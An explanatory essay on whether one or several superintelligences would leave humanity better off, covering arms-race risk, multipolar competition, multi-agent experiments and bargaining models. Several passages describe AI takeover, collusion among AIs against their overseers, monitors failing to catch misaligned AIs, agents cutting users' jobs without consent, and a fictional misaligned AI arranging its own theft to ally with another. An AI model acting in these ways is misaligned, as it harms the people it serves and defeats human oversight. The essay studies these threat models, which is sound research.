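Most people would presumably consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, in which case neither state should race. But governments act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues think the scope for a moratorium is still limited, although growing. They also expect it to shrink if more states are involved. They base this on the earlier racing model, because their own covers only two states that each make a single decision.

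Racing to build the only superintelligence could start the war that having only one is supposed to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that if the United States races for superintelligence, it could be overtaken, trigger a war or lose control of the AI. An AI's abilities are harder to measure than a stock of missiles and planes, so two states might go to war because each believed it would win. A state might also strike early if it feared its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would give either side such a lead, because countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues answer that even an unjustified fear can make states quick to attack in a crisis. A single project that the major powers agreed to build together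 would avoid much of this danger.

### When caring about people costs something

Even if the AIs never fight and their developers take proper care, competition could gradually eliminate whatever doesn't help anyone compete. Bostrom considers digital workers that employers can copy cheaply in the chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar scenarios. Employers would keep adding copies until wages fell to the cost of running one more, which could be far below what a human needs to live on. Bostrom compares human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. People with savings might become very rich, because they would own part of a much larger economy. Over a longer period, though, competition could favour minds that had given up play, art or even consciousness, if any of these slowed them down.

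In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells several stories in which this kind of pressure leads to human extinction without anyone intending it. Companies that adopt software to do managers' jobs pull ahead of those that don't. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another and do so too fast for regulators to follow. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies' goals don't include human survival, everyone depends on them and nobody can shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

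Critch varies the details of the scenario. Software may replace managers before engineers or the reverse, and banks may automate or lose their business to digital currencies. The outcome is the same each time, because any company that holds back loses its place to one that doesn't. Critch therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as aligning each AI.

These stories don't fully explain why everyone would die if the AIs were aligned. A company run by an aligned AI could automate, trade and produce as fast as any other and still use the proceeds as its human owners wished. If oxygen ran short, its AI would try to secure some for them. For everyone to die, either the AIs must have stopped serving their owners, which is ordinary misalignment, or the owners must have given up control. The second is plausible, since a board might tell its AI to stop asking for approval because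 competitors' AIs no longer did, even while wishing that every board would slow down together. Still, an AI that understood where this was heading and cared about its owners would warn them, and a few large governments could force companies to slow down. The danger seems greatest when alignment is partial, so that AIs please their owners from day to day without protecting their deeper interests.

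How much aligned AIs would lose by caring about people depends on whether caring slows their growth or uses a fixed amount of resources each year. Suppose they start with 10% of all resources. If caring makes their holdings grow 1% more slowly every year than everyone else's, their share falls to about 4% after 100 years and to less than 0.1% after 500. Suppose instead that everyone's holdings grow by 10% a year and caring uses a fixed amount each year, equal to 1% of what the aligned AIs had at the start. That amount soon becomes tiny compared with their wealth, and their share settles at about 9%. Keeping people alive looks more like the fixed amount, since people need a certain amount of food, air and space however large the economy becomes. Asking people's permission before every decision looks more like a permanent slowdown in growth.

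Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) offers a general reason to expect aligned AIs to keep their share. The assumption is that an equally powerful group of humans could adapt any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, and gain about as much influence. This influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it. For example, if an unaligned AI would build factories first and pursue its final goals later, an aligned AI could build the same factories and let people decide afterwards how to use them. The name comes from a game theory proof that the first player in certain symmetrical games can't be at a disadvantage, because they could copy any winning strategy the second player had.

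If the assumption held perfectly, aligned AIs that started with 10% of all resources could expect to end up with about 10% of the influence over the future, despite competition. But people might not survive to benefit from it, because they are easier to kill than machines. An unaligned AI could release an engineered disease, or threaten to, and an aligned AI couldn't use the same strategy as effectively because disease can't infect its rival.

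Relying on human judgement could also put aligned AIs at a disadvantage. The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues a goal as well as possible, especially if unaligned AIs exploit those mistakes. People may also be unable to understand the subtle strategies that their AIs would need to copy. Christiano replied that an aligned AI could follow a broad instruction, such as to acquire resources while leaving its user in control, without needing approval for each business decision. This works only if the AI can tell what its user would want on reflection, and Dai doubted that an AI could both defer to people and remain competitive. Christiano did accept that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

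The assumption also does not account for how hard alignment is. If nobody knew how to build an aligned AI as capable as the best unaligned one, there might be no equally powerful copy to make. A sole aligned superintelligence could be slower or less efficient without a competitor taking advantage.

### Experiments with groups of current AIs

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents that behave well individually also produce good results as a group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving every user with a team that had a separate agent for each user. It covered 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, with up to five models and usually 20 runs per scenario and arrangement. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs overnight than their shared computing budget allowed. In another, dozens of patients' agents tried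 to get urgent appointments at a full clinic. The other two involved programmers waiting to merge their changes before a deadline, and groups of people ordering food or booking trips together.

Teams did worse than the single agent in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. A team of Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages achieved 30%, and a team that couldn't achieved 7%. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the proportion of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

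GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored better overall than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group's total can improve while some of its members lose out.

Simple changes often closed the gap between teams and a single agent. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader told to rank jobs by value, teams of Claude agents with four or eight users beat the single agent, although the largest teams still did worse. In the clinic setting, giving every agent three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without them. In the programming setting, Opus 5 agents did about as well with a shared list of priorities as with a leader. Rival superintelligences may therefore need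 shared rules more than they need a leader. But Paliskara and colleagues wrote the rules and gave them to every agent, while rival superintelligences would have to agree on rules themselves.

A shared goal doesn't prevent these failures. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treating only the 27 sepsis patients it needed to catch, out of 100 patients in the test, would have cost $1,445 per patient. So the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmers, all running the same model. Srinivasan and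 colleagues repeated each arrangement about 30 times for each of five Anthropic models.

For Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower with a team than with a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 and 5 for two weaker models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models were therefore not consistently better or worse at working safely in teams.

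The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been that no agent took responsibility for the whole system. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, detect that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, 84% of the average gap disappeared. This explanation fitted the news task less well. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most effective change was to give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety document for everyone.

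Neither experiment included misaligned superintelligences, wars or rivals able to destroy one another, so the results don't show how likely those dangers are. The single agent in *Worse Together* also tried to serve every user fairly, but a single superintelligence might not, which is why gambling on one is dangerous. The results are more relevant to what several aligned AIs could achieve. Ten of them might waste much of their combined share, or each might leave a shared danger for the others to deal with unless they had agreed who would do it.

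A single superintelligence could have the same problem if it worked as many copies. The teams in *Aligning AI Teams* were copies of one model with a shared task, so they resemble the inside of a single AI system more than a world of rivals. A single superintelligence would have the power to make someone responsible for safety, but it would first have to notice that no one was responsible for it.

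## The case that human leverage matters more than the number of AIs

The number of AIs may matter less than the arguments for one or for several suggest. People's fate could depend mostly on their leverage, meaning what an AI would lose if they resisted or refused to cooperate. Pessimists expect people to have no leverage, so misaligned AIs would push them aside whether there was one or a hundred. Optimists think even a sole misaligned ruler would keep people alive, because they would still produce things useful to it.

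### Deals that leave humans out

Humanity could lose control of its future without any one AI taking over, if nearly all the most capable AIs were misaligned and together ran most of science and industry. People could then be in the same position as chimpanzees, which are at humanity's mercy even though no single person or government rules the world. Rivalries between people don't give chimpanzees any power.

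In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the hope that rival AIs would need laws that also protect people. They argue that two AIs could respect each other's property without accepting that humans own most of the Earth. An AI that took human property, they say, wouldn't be seen as a thief by other AIs, just as a farmer who collects a hen's eggs isn't seen as one by the neighbours.

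AIs might also be able to make deals in ways that people couldn't. Two AIs could inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted. People offered the same arrangement probably couldn't tell whether the design was fair or meant to cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a legal order that kept people in charge to a city whose laws gave mice most of the property and the power to make all the big decisions. We couldn't predict how the human residents would end up in control, but we could be fairly sure that they would.

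In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares are equally doubtful about playing AIs off against each other. They argue in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* that AIs clever enough to matter would probably collude, so adding more is unlikely to help developers who can't get one to do good work. There may also be fewer minds to set against each other than there are AIs. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, imagined one to five companies each running a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, with about ten minds deciding almost everything.

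AIs may have trouble making deals with each other. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) gives two reasons to doubt that AIs could simply merge their goals: an AI's values may not fit into an explicit formula, and each AI might suspect the other of hiding its real code. But a failed deal wouldn't necessarily help people, who could die if the AIs then went to war.

Another pessimistic argument, which doesn't require AIs to collude, is that human values may be fragile, meaning that a world shaped thoroughly by slightly different goals would contain almost nothing that people care about. If three AIs divided the universe and filled it with paperclips, staples and drawing pins, the result would be as worthless to us as if one AI had filled it with paperclips. Rivalry might stop AIs from pursuing their goals to such extremes, or lead to something richer than any of them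 had planned, but it's unclear why that would be better for people whose goals none of the AIs shared.

These arguments assume that no AI with real power is on humanity's side. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists as one of the book's premises that a superintelligence would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect. If one of the AIs making the deal were aligned, people wouldn't need to take part themselves, and their inability to read another AI's code wouldn't matter because the aligned AI could read it for them.

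The number of AIs then matters because it affects the chance that humanity has such a representative. Having ten independent AIs instead of one raises this chance from 10% to 65% if p is 0.1, but only from 0.1% to 1% if p is 0.001. If p is that low, the pessimists are right that humanity's prospects are dismal either way. The representative would also need bargaining power, since a misaligned majority might exclude it too.

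If values are extremely fragile, very few AIs would count as aligned and p would be close to zero. But fragility matters more for how good the future is than for whether people survive. An AI with a slightly mistaken idea of helpfulness might waste most of the galaxies and still keep everyone on Earth alive.

### What a selfish AI would lose by taking everything

Thompson considers four cases in which a misaligned superintelligence might have reasons to hold back. In the running example, an AI that wants to make paperclips needs zinc, which it can either buy from people or steal from them.

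In the first, people can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity and computing power. The AI would rather steal than buy, but would rather buy than be punished. People also lose something by punishing it, so the threat is credible only if they would lose more by letting the theft go. An AI could therefore get away with small thefts, just as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

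In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals. Each AI can take what it likes within its own territory, and people can move some of their zinc production to another AI's territory. In each round, the local AI can take everything or "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. If it ever takes everything, people leave for good.

Suppose the AI gets S in a round when it takes everything, T when it skims, and s in each later round after people have left. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it puts on income one round from now compared with the same income today. An impatient AI has a δ near 0 and a patient one has a δ near 1. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ), while taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI skims if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

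δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is what the AI would gain today by taking everything instead of skimming. The left side is how much its income would then fall in the next round, discounted for the delay.

For example, let S be 10, T be 6 and s be 2. The condition becomes 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI skims if δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, skimming is worth 60 and taking everything is worth 28. At δ = 0.4, skimming is worth 10 and taking everything is worth about 11.3, so the AI takes everything.

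In the third case, people have nowhere to flee, either because one AI has no serious rivals or because the AIs collude. People who expect to lose whatever they make produce less, so the same condition applies and a patient AI taxes them. It might even limit its own powers, for instance by committing to a fixed tax, if that encouraged people to produce more. Thompson warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could backfire by making them impatient.

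People would probably survive under either a monopolist or rivals. In the formulas, they do worse under the monopolist only when the AI is impatient, because they lose the same amount per round to a patient AI in either case. Suppose people lose 10 in a round when an impatient AI takes everything, and 7 in a round under a rival. Over ten rounds, they would lose 73 if they could flee to the rival after the first round and 100 if they couldn't. Competition might also reduce how much a patient AI skims, as Thompson suggests, but the model doesn't calculate this.

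In the fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. It can't steal zinc that nobody has produced yet, so people protect themselves by producing only what they need to live. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Suppose a trade is worth 8 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 4. The AI pays in advance if it values later income at least half as much as present income, and otherwise it leaves people alone.

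Thompson presents this as the bleakest case, yet people who receive advance payment get the full benefit of trade, which leaves them better off in the model than being taxed. This result depends on the AI being unable to force people to work. Thompson accepts that the third case could include slavery, in which a patient owner would give people food, healthcare and education because healthy workers produce more.

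In Thompson's model, the worst outcome therefore requires an impatient AI and people who can neither punish it nor flee. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because a digital mind has no natural lifespan. But a long life may not be enough to make an AI patient. If it could double its resources every round by investing them, one unit now would be worth two in the next round. Its δ would then be 0.5, even if it cared equally about every round.

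### When AIs no longer need people

Thompson's cases assume that people produce something the AI can't get as cheaply without them. In the example, the AI's income fell from 6 to 2 per round after it took everything, because people stopped supplying zinc. If the AI had robots that could run the mines and earn it 7 per round, the condition would become 3δ ≥ 4, which no δ below 1 can satisfy. Once running the mines earns the AI more than taxing the miners, its patience no longer protects people. Fleeing wouldn't help much either, because the ore would stay behind and a rival with its own robots would have little use for the miners.

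AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because we can't communicate with them, even though ants can do many things we can't. AIs could talk to people easily, but at some point they may be able to do everything people do.

Economists often reply that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), trade in hot dogs and buns saves the more productive country one hour of work out of 26 and the less productive one five hours out of 50. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that the stronger country gains more from trading than from seizing its neighbour's land, or that the weaker one would earn enough to live on. Bostrom's comparison of human workers to horses illustrates the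 second problem.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what happens as an AI's dependence on people declines. People and an AI divide one unit of resources, and people get a share x. If that share is enough to keep people working, the AI produces κ per unit of resources it keeps, where κ is its capability. Without their work it produces only θκ per unit, so θ measures its independence, from 0 (it produces nothing without people) to 1 (it doesn't need them).

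An AI that doesn't care about people can either keep everything and produce θκ, or cooperate and produce (1 − x)κ. It cooperates only if x is less than 1 − θ. Capability (κ) cancels out, so a more powerful AI isn't less willing to trade unless it also needs people less.

Mohseni then asks whether people would be at least as well off as they were before AI. If AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, people need only a third of them to match their old standard of living, and a deal can make both sides better off only if θ is below two-thirds. If resources become thirty times as productive, people need only a thirtieth, and such a deal remains possible until θ reaches about 0.97. At θ = 1, the AI gains nothing by giving people any share.

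People could lose out well before then, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would get if it failed, called their disagreement point. An AI could push this point below their old standard of living by fighting them or outbidding them for land and energy. In Mohseni's main example, the AI's bargaining power grows with its independence, and the deal stops making people better off when θ reaches about 0.34. A deal that benefits both sides remains possible until θ reaches two-thirds, but above 0.34 the AI is strong enough to insist on one that is worse for people.

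The number of AIs matters while they still need people. Mohseni considers several AIs that compete to be humanity's only partner. They bid up the human share to 1 − θ, the point where the winner gains nothing from winning. At θ = 0.9, competition could raise the human share to 10%, while a single AI with all the bargaining power might offer much less. At θ = 1, the AIs have no demand for what people supply, so the best offer is zero however many AIs compete.

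The number of people who control a vital input also matters. If several groups can each supply it, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement point. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the computing supply. This group stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. Everyone else already depends on the AI's goodwill at θ = 0.5.

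People might also keep some leverage by being able to do damage. If they needed a third of all resources and could destroy 40% of what the AI produced, threatening to do so would secure that third even at θ = 1. But if the AI's output grew tenfold while the damage they could do stayed the same, they could destroy only 4%, and the threat would no longer be enough.

Without leverage, people have to rely on the AI caring about them. Mohseni gives the AI an alignment level, α, which is the weight it puts on human well-being. The rest goes to its own goal. Suppose people need a third of all resources and the AI is fully independent. In the model's units, α must be above about 0.35 if κ is 1 and above about 0.98 if κ is 100. The requirement rises with κ because a more capable AI gives up more of its own goal for every unit of resources it leaves to people.

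Having several AIs that care about people doesn't solve this problem, because anything one of them gives to people also satisfies the others, so each would prefer that the others do the giving. In Mohseni's model, AIs that give less keep more and grow faster. If even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to the level that matches life before AI, or below it. This gives reason to doubt that one well-aligned AI among many could support people generously forever. That level could still be quite comfortable, so the result doesn't show that people would die.

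Penalties could stop the less generous AIs from spreading. Suppose aligned AIs leave people 10% of their resources, while misaligned ones leave nothing but have a 50% chance of losing 30% of what they hold. The expected penalty is 15%, more than the 10% that aligned AIs give up, so misaligned AIs grow more slowly. If monitors caught only a quarter of them, the penalty would be 7.5% and misaligned AIs would take over. If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, the outcome also depends on the share of resources that misaligned AIs hold at the start. In the first example, they die out if they start with less than a third and take over if they start with more.

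### Whether people are cheap enough to spare

People without leverage might still survive if AIs had to give up almost nothing to spare them. Mohseni accepts that people could remain as well off as before if an AI could get what it wanted without taking anything they have. Some people expect superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is very large.

Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 0.000000045% of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The equivalent for the billionaire Bernard Arnault would be giving up $77 of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford that, but he wouldn't necessarily give it to a stranger who asked. An AI that had no interest in people would have no reason to accept even a tiny loss for them, and Yudkowsky thinks the same would be true of a group of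 such AIs.

An AI still confined to the Earth would also have to give up a large part of what it could use, so it would need to show restraint long before restraint became a small sacrifice.

If an AI cares slightly about people, the outcome depends on how it values additional resources. If it values every extra paperclip equally, it weighs its concern for people against the number of paperclips that the Earth's sunlight could produce, and that number stays the same however many resources it already has. Now suppose it values its resources at the square root of their quantity. Giving up one unit reduces that value by about 0.05 when it has 100 units, but by only 0.0005 when it has a million. A slight concern for people might not outweigh the first loss but could easily outweigh the second.

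In Mohseni's results, about 42% of 16,384 combinations of assumptions required an α of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when that value didn't grow. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities, but they suggest that slight concern is enough only if there is some limit to the resources an AI would seek.

Several AIs would be safer than one if any single AI that cared enough could pay for everyone's survival. If each AI independently had a 20% chance of caring enough, having ten AIs instead of one would raise the chance of survival from 20% to 89%. Even an AI with only 1% of all income could compensate the others for the sunlight they gave up with about 0.0000045% of its income. But the others might demand much more once they knew that it cared.

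One AI would be safer than several if people's best hope were an AI that didn't care about them but was satisfied with limited resources. As sole ruler, it might leave most of the Sun's light unused and prevent anyone from building a greedier AI. With several AIs, a single greedy one could take the light that the others left, unless they stopped it. If each AI had an even chance of being easily satisfied, a single AI would leave people their sunlight half the time, but ten AIs would all be easily satisfied only about 0.1% of the time. Yudkowsky doubts that such AIs would be common, because a company would probably replace an AI that wanted very little with one that worked harder.

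## How bargaining would divide resources between aligned and misaligned AIs

People with no leverage of their own depend on what an aligned AI can win for them from rival AIs that don't share its goals. Bargaining theory gives some idea of how much that would be. The estimates below assume that AIs keep every deal they make and don't launch surprise attacks.

### Nash's solution

Two parties who can both gain from a deal usually have many deals to choose from. If a seller would take anything above $100 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay anything up to $200, every price in between leaves both better off, and self-interest alone doesn't determine which price they agree on. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash showed that a few plausible conditions are enough to determine a single deal.

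A party's gain from a deal is its utility from the deal minus its utility at the disagreement point, which is the outcome if talks fail. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. At a price of $150, the buyer and seller each gain $50, so the product is 2,500. At $120, the buyer gains $80 and the seller gains $20, so the product is 1,600.

Nash derived this rule from four conditions:

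- The parties never choose a deal if another available deal would be better for both.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount.
- Taking away deals that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice.
- The units of utility don't matter, so doubling all of one party's numbers changes nothing.

Only the product rule satisfies all four conditions. To prove this, Nash rescaled the utilities so that the deal with the largest product gives each side a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of such a deal with the largest-product deal would produce an even larger product. All the available deals therefore fit inside a bigger, symmetrical set with the same limit of 2. The first two conditions select the deal that gives each side 1 from this bigger set, and the third condition means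 the parties still choose it when the extra deals are removed.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash also derived the solution from a model of the negotiation itself. This makes it easier to read the solution as a prediction about selfish bargainers and not just as an ideal of fairness. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from different conditions and arrives at an alternative rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

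### Two AIs that could fight

Suppose that an aligned AI and a misaligned one could fight a war for all resources. The aligned AI would win with probability w, the war would destroy a fraction c of the resources, and the loser would get nothing. If both are risk-neutral, their disagreement points are w(1 − c) and (1 − w)(1 − c). These add up to 1 − c, so a deal saves c. Nash's solution gives each side half of the saving:

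aligned share = w(1 − c) + c/2.

Suppose the aligned AI has a 10% chance of winning a fight (w = 0.1) and fighting would destroy 20% of the resources (c = 0.2). If they fought, the aligned AI would expect to get 8% of the resources and the misaligned AI 72%. Making a deal would save the other 20%, and splitting that equally would give the aligned AI 18% in total and the misaligned AI 82%.

The aligned AI gets a larger share than its 10% chance of winning because the misaligned AI would lose more from a war. A war would destroy 20 points, reducing the misaligned AI's expected winnings by 18 points and the aligned AI's by 2. But either AI can block a deal, so they split equally the 20 points saved by avoiding war. The table shows the aligned AI's share for other values.

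| Aligned AI's chance of winning | War destroys nothing | War destroys 20% | War destroys 50% | War destroys 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 26% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 70% | 54% |

The more destructive a war between two AIs would be, the closer their bargain comes to an even split of resources. This helps a weak aligned AI but hurts a strong one by the same amount. Suppose humanity builds two AIs, one with a 90% chance of beating the other, and each has an independent 10% chance of being aligned. If alignment is unrelated to strength, the two effects cancel, and the expected share of resources going to aligned AIs is 10%, the same as with a single AI. If the two AIs fought whenever their goals differed, that share would be about 8%.

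Bargaining also doesn't fully make up for an aligned AI's disadvantage in war. If the aligned AI always had only a 10% chance of beating a misaligned one, the expected share would be about 4% with deals and 2% with wars, while a single AI with the same p would still give 10%. In these examples, bargaining improves on war but doesn't raise the expected share above what a single AI would provide.

An aligned AI may also have a worse disagreement point than its military strength implies, because it cares about the people a war would kill. Suppose it considers those deaths as bad as losing a further 10% of all resources. Its disagreement point then falls from 8% to −2%, and its share of the deal falls from 18% to 13%. A misaligned AI therefore has a reason to build weapons that endanger people, even if it never intends to use them.

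### What caution costs

Risk aversion usually weakens a bargainer. Suppose that two AIs divide all resources and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Two risk-neutral AIs would take half each. If the aligned AI is instead risk-averse and values a share x at √x, the division that maximises the product of the two AIs' utilities, √x × (1 − x), gives the aligned AI one third.

The AI with square-root utility gets the smaller share because talks might collapse. When the AIs are close to agreement, each has to decide whether to hold out for slightly more at a small risk of losing everything. The AI with square-root utility would gain little utility from a larger share and has a lot to lose, so it concedes sooner.

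*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates the general result, which Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981. If one bargainer is more risk-averse than another for every gamble, any opponent would do better against the more risk-averse one. The theorem covers both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

The threat of war has a similar effect. Suppose that the two AIs have even odds and a war would destroy nothing. With square-root utility, the aligned AI values the war at ½, the same as a sure 25%. Its risk-neutral rival values the war at 50% of all resources. Any deal that gives the aligned AI between 25% and 50% is therefore better than war for both. Nash's solution maximises

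(√x − ½) × (½ − x),

and the answer is about 37%. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also gives 37%, so the choice of rule hardly matters here. If the aligned AI were the risk-neutral one, it would get 63%, which is one reason why developers might train AIs to be risk-averse.

If aligned AIs bargain cautiously, their expected share of resources can be lower with several AIs than with one. For example, two equally strong AIs might each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned. If an aligned AI gets 37% of resources whenever it faces a misaligned one, the expected share for aligned AIs is 7.7%, compared with 10% if there is only one AI. But the chance that aligned AIs get a substantial share rises from 10% to 19%.

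A weak and cautious aligned AI can still gain from a deal. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of winning and a war that destroys 20%, square-root utility would lower its share from 18% to about 11%. That is still more than the 8% it would get on average from fighting.

Rausser and Simon argue that caution weakens a bargainer less reliably than economists had assumed. Under Nash's solution, a bargainer's strength depends on its attitude towards gambles with bad outcomes, especially the collapse of the talks. They proved that one bargainer can be more cautious than another about every gamble that avoids very bad outcomes and still be tougher against every opponent. An AI that was careful with everyday investments might therefore bargain hard if it didn't much fear a breakdown. But an aligned AI would probably fear a breakdown a good deal, because people might not survive it.

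Risk aversion can even be an advantage when a deal might leave a party worse off than no agreement, because a cautious party needs better terms before it will accept that risk (Roth and Rothblum, 1982, *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*).

Suppose that in a standoff, each AI can safely keep 25% of the resources, and the other half is wasted. They could instead start a joint project that has an 80% chance of making all the resources usable and otherwise leaves both with nothing. Two risk-neutral AIs would agree to share the proceeds equally. A risk-averse aligned AI with square-root utility would get about 53% from a risk-neutral rival, as compensation for giving up its safe holding. Caution could therefore raise the aligned AI's share if a deal between superintelligences relied on untested technology.

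### When the AIs want different things

In the cases so far, the AIs wanted the same resources, so any gain for one was a loss for the other. Nash's paper includes an example in which both sides can gain. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They can swap goods but have no money. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, while the book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Trading the existing goods raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5.

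AIs with different goals could gain in the same way. Suppose the Earth provides 60% of the value an aligned AI could ever get, and distant space provides 40%. For a misaligned AI that wants raw materials, the Earth provides 1% and space 99%. If they fought, the war would destroy nothing and the aligned AI would have a 10% chance of winning, so the expected value of fighting is 10% of the maximum for the aligned AI and 90% for its rival. Nash's solution gives the Earth to the aligned AI, which gets 60% of its maximum value, and all of space to the misaligned AI, which gets 99%.

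In this example, the aligned AI gets almost none of the resources, because the Earth is a tiny part of the universe. But people still survive and keep what matters most to them if their AI can defend the Earth or the other AI keeps the agreement. So when goals differ this much, the aligned AI's share of resources is a poor guide to how well people do.

The size of these gains depends on how people value space. If the aligned AI served people who wanted as many happy lives as possible, it would value distant galaxies almost as much as the misaligned AI does, so giving them up would be a serious loss. The two AIs would also have little to trade if the misaligned AI urgently needed the Earth's materials to begin its expansion.

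### Coalitions

With three or more AIs, some can join forces against the rest. Suppose three equally strong AIs, A, B and C, each start with a third of the resources, and any two could take everything from the other without losses. A and B could do better by shutting out C and taking half each. C could then offer A 60% to change sides, keeping 40% for itself. B, now left with nothing, could offer C half, and C would accept.

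No division ends this process, because at least one AI always holds something that the other two could seize and share. The same is true with more than three AIs if any majority can take everything. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by itself, and here it is empty.

If a majority of AIs could take everything, an aligned minority could do well or badly. Suppose there are nine equally strong AIs, one of them aligned, and any five can take all the resources. If every group of five is equally likely to form and its members share equally, the aligned AI has a five-in-nine chance of being in the winning group and getting a fifth. Its average share is 11%, the same as under equal division, but it has a 44% chance of getting nothing. Majority rule would therefore bring back much of the all-or-nothing risk that having several AIs reduces.

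Aligned AIs could improve their position by acting together. Suppose three of the nine are aligned and join coalitions only as a bloc, while the six misaligned AIs act separately. These seven parties join a coalition in random order, and whichever one completes a majority of five AIs can claim the whole prize. The bloc completes the majority if two, three or four of the single AIs have joined before it. That covers three of its seven possible positions, so it gets 43% of the prize on average, although it has only a third of the strength. But if five of the six misaligned AIs unite, they need no help from the bloc and can leave it with nothing.

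Partners might choose an aligned AI because it asks for less. A cautious AI that would accept 15% of the resources leaves more for its partners than a bold one that insists on 30%. So although caution weakens an AI when it bargains with one other party, it could help when several parties are looking for partners. Competition also helped the weaker side in Thompson's model, where rival AIs took less from people to stop them from leaving. However, an aligned AI would be a less useful ally if it refused to join attacks that would kill people.

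The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, describes two misaligned AIs that form a coalition and bargain with an aligned one. Agent-4, a misaligned American AI, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned and is later called Deep-2. Each would probably end up powerless against the United States without the other. Together they gain control of weapons in many countries and approach Elara-3, an aligned American AI. The three agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space and Agent-4 and Elara-3 will get 25% each. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

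The two misaligned AIs get three quarters of space even though they would probably lose a war. Shortly before the negotiations, they estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%. In the scenario, they succeed because Elara-3 is risk-averse and horrified by the deaths a war would cause.

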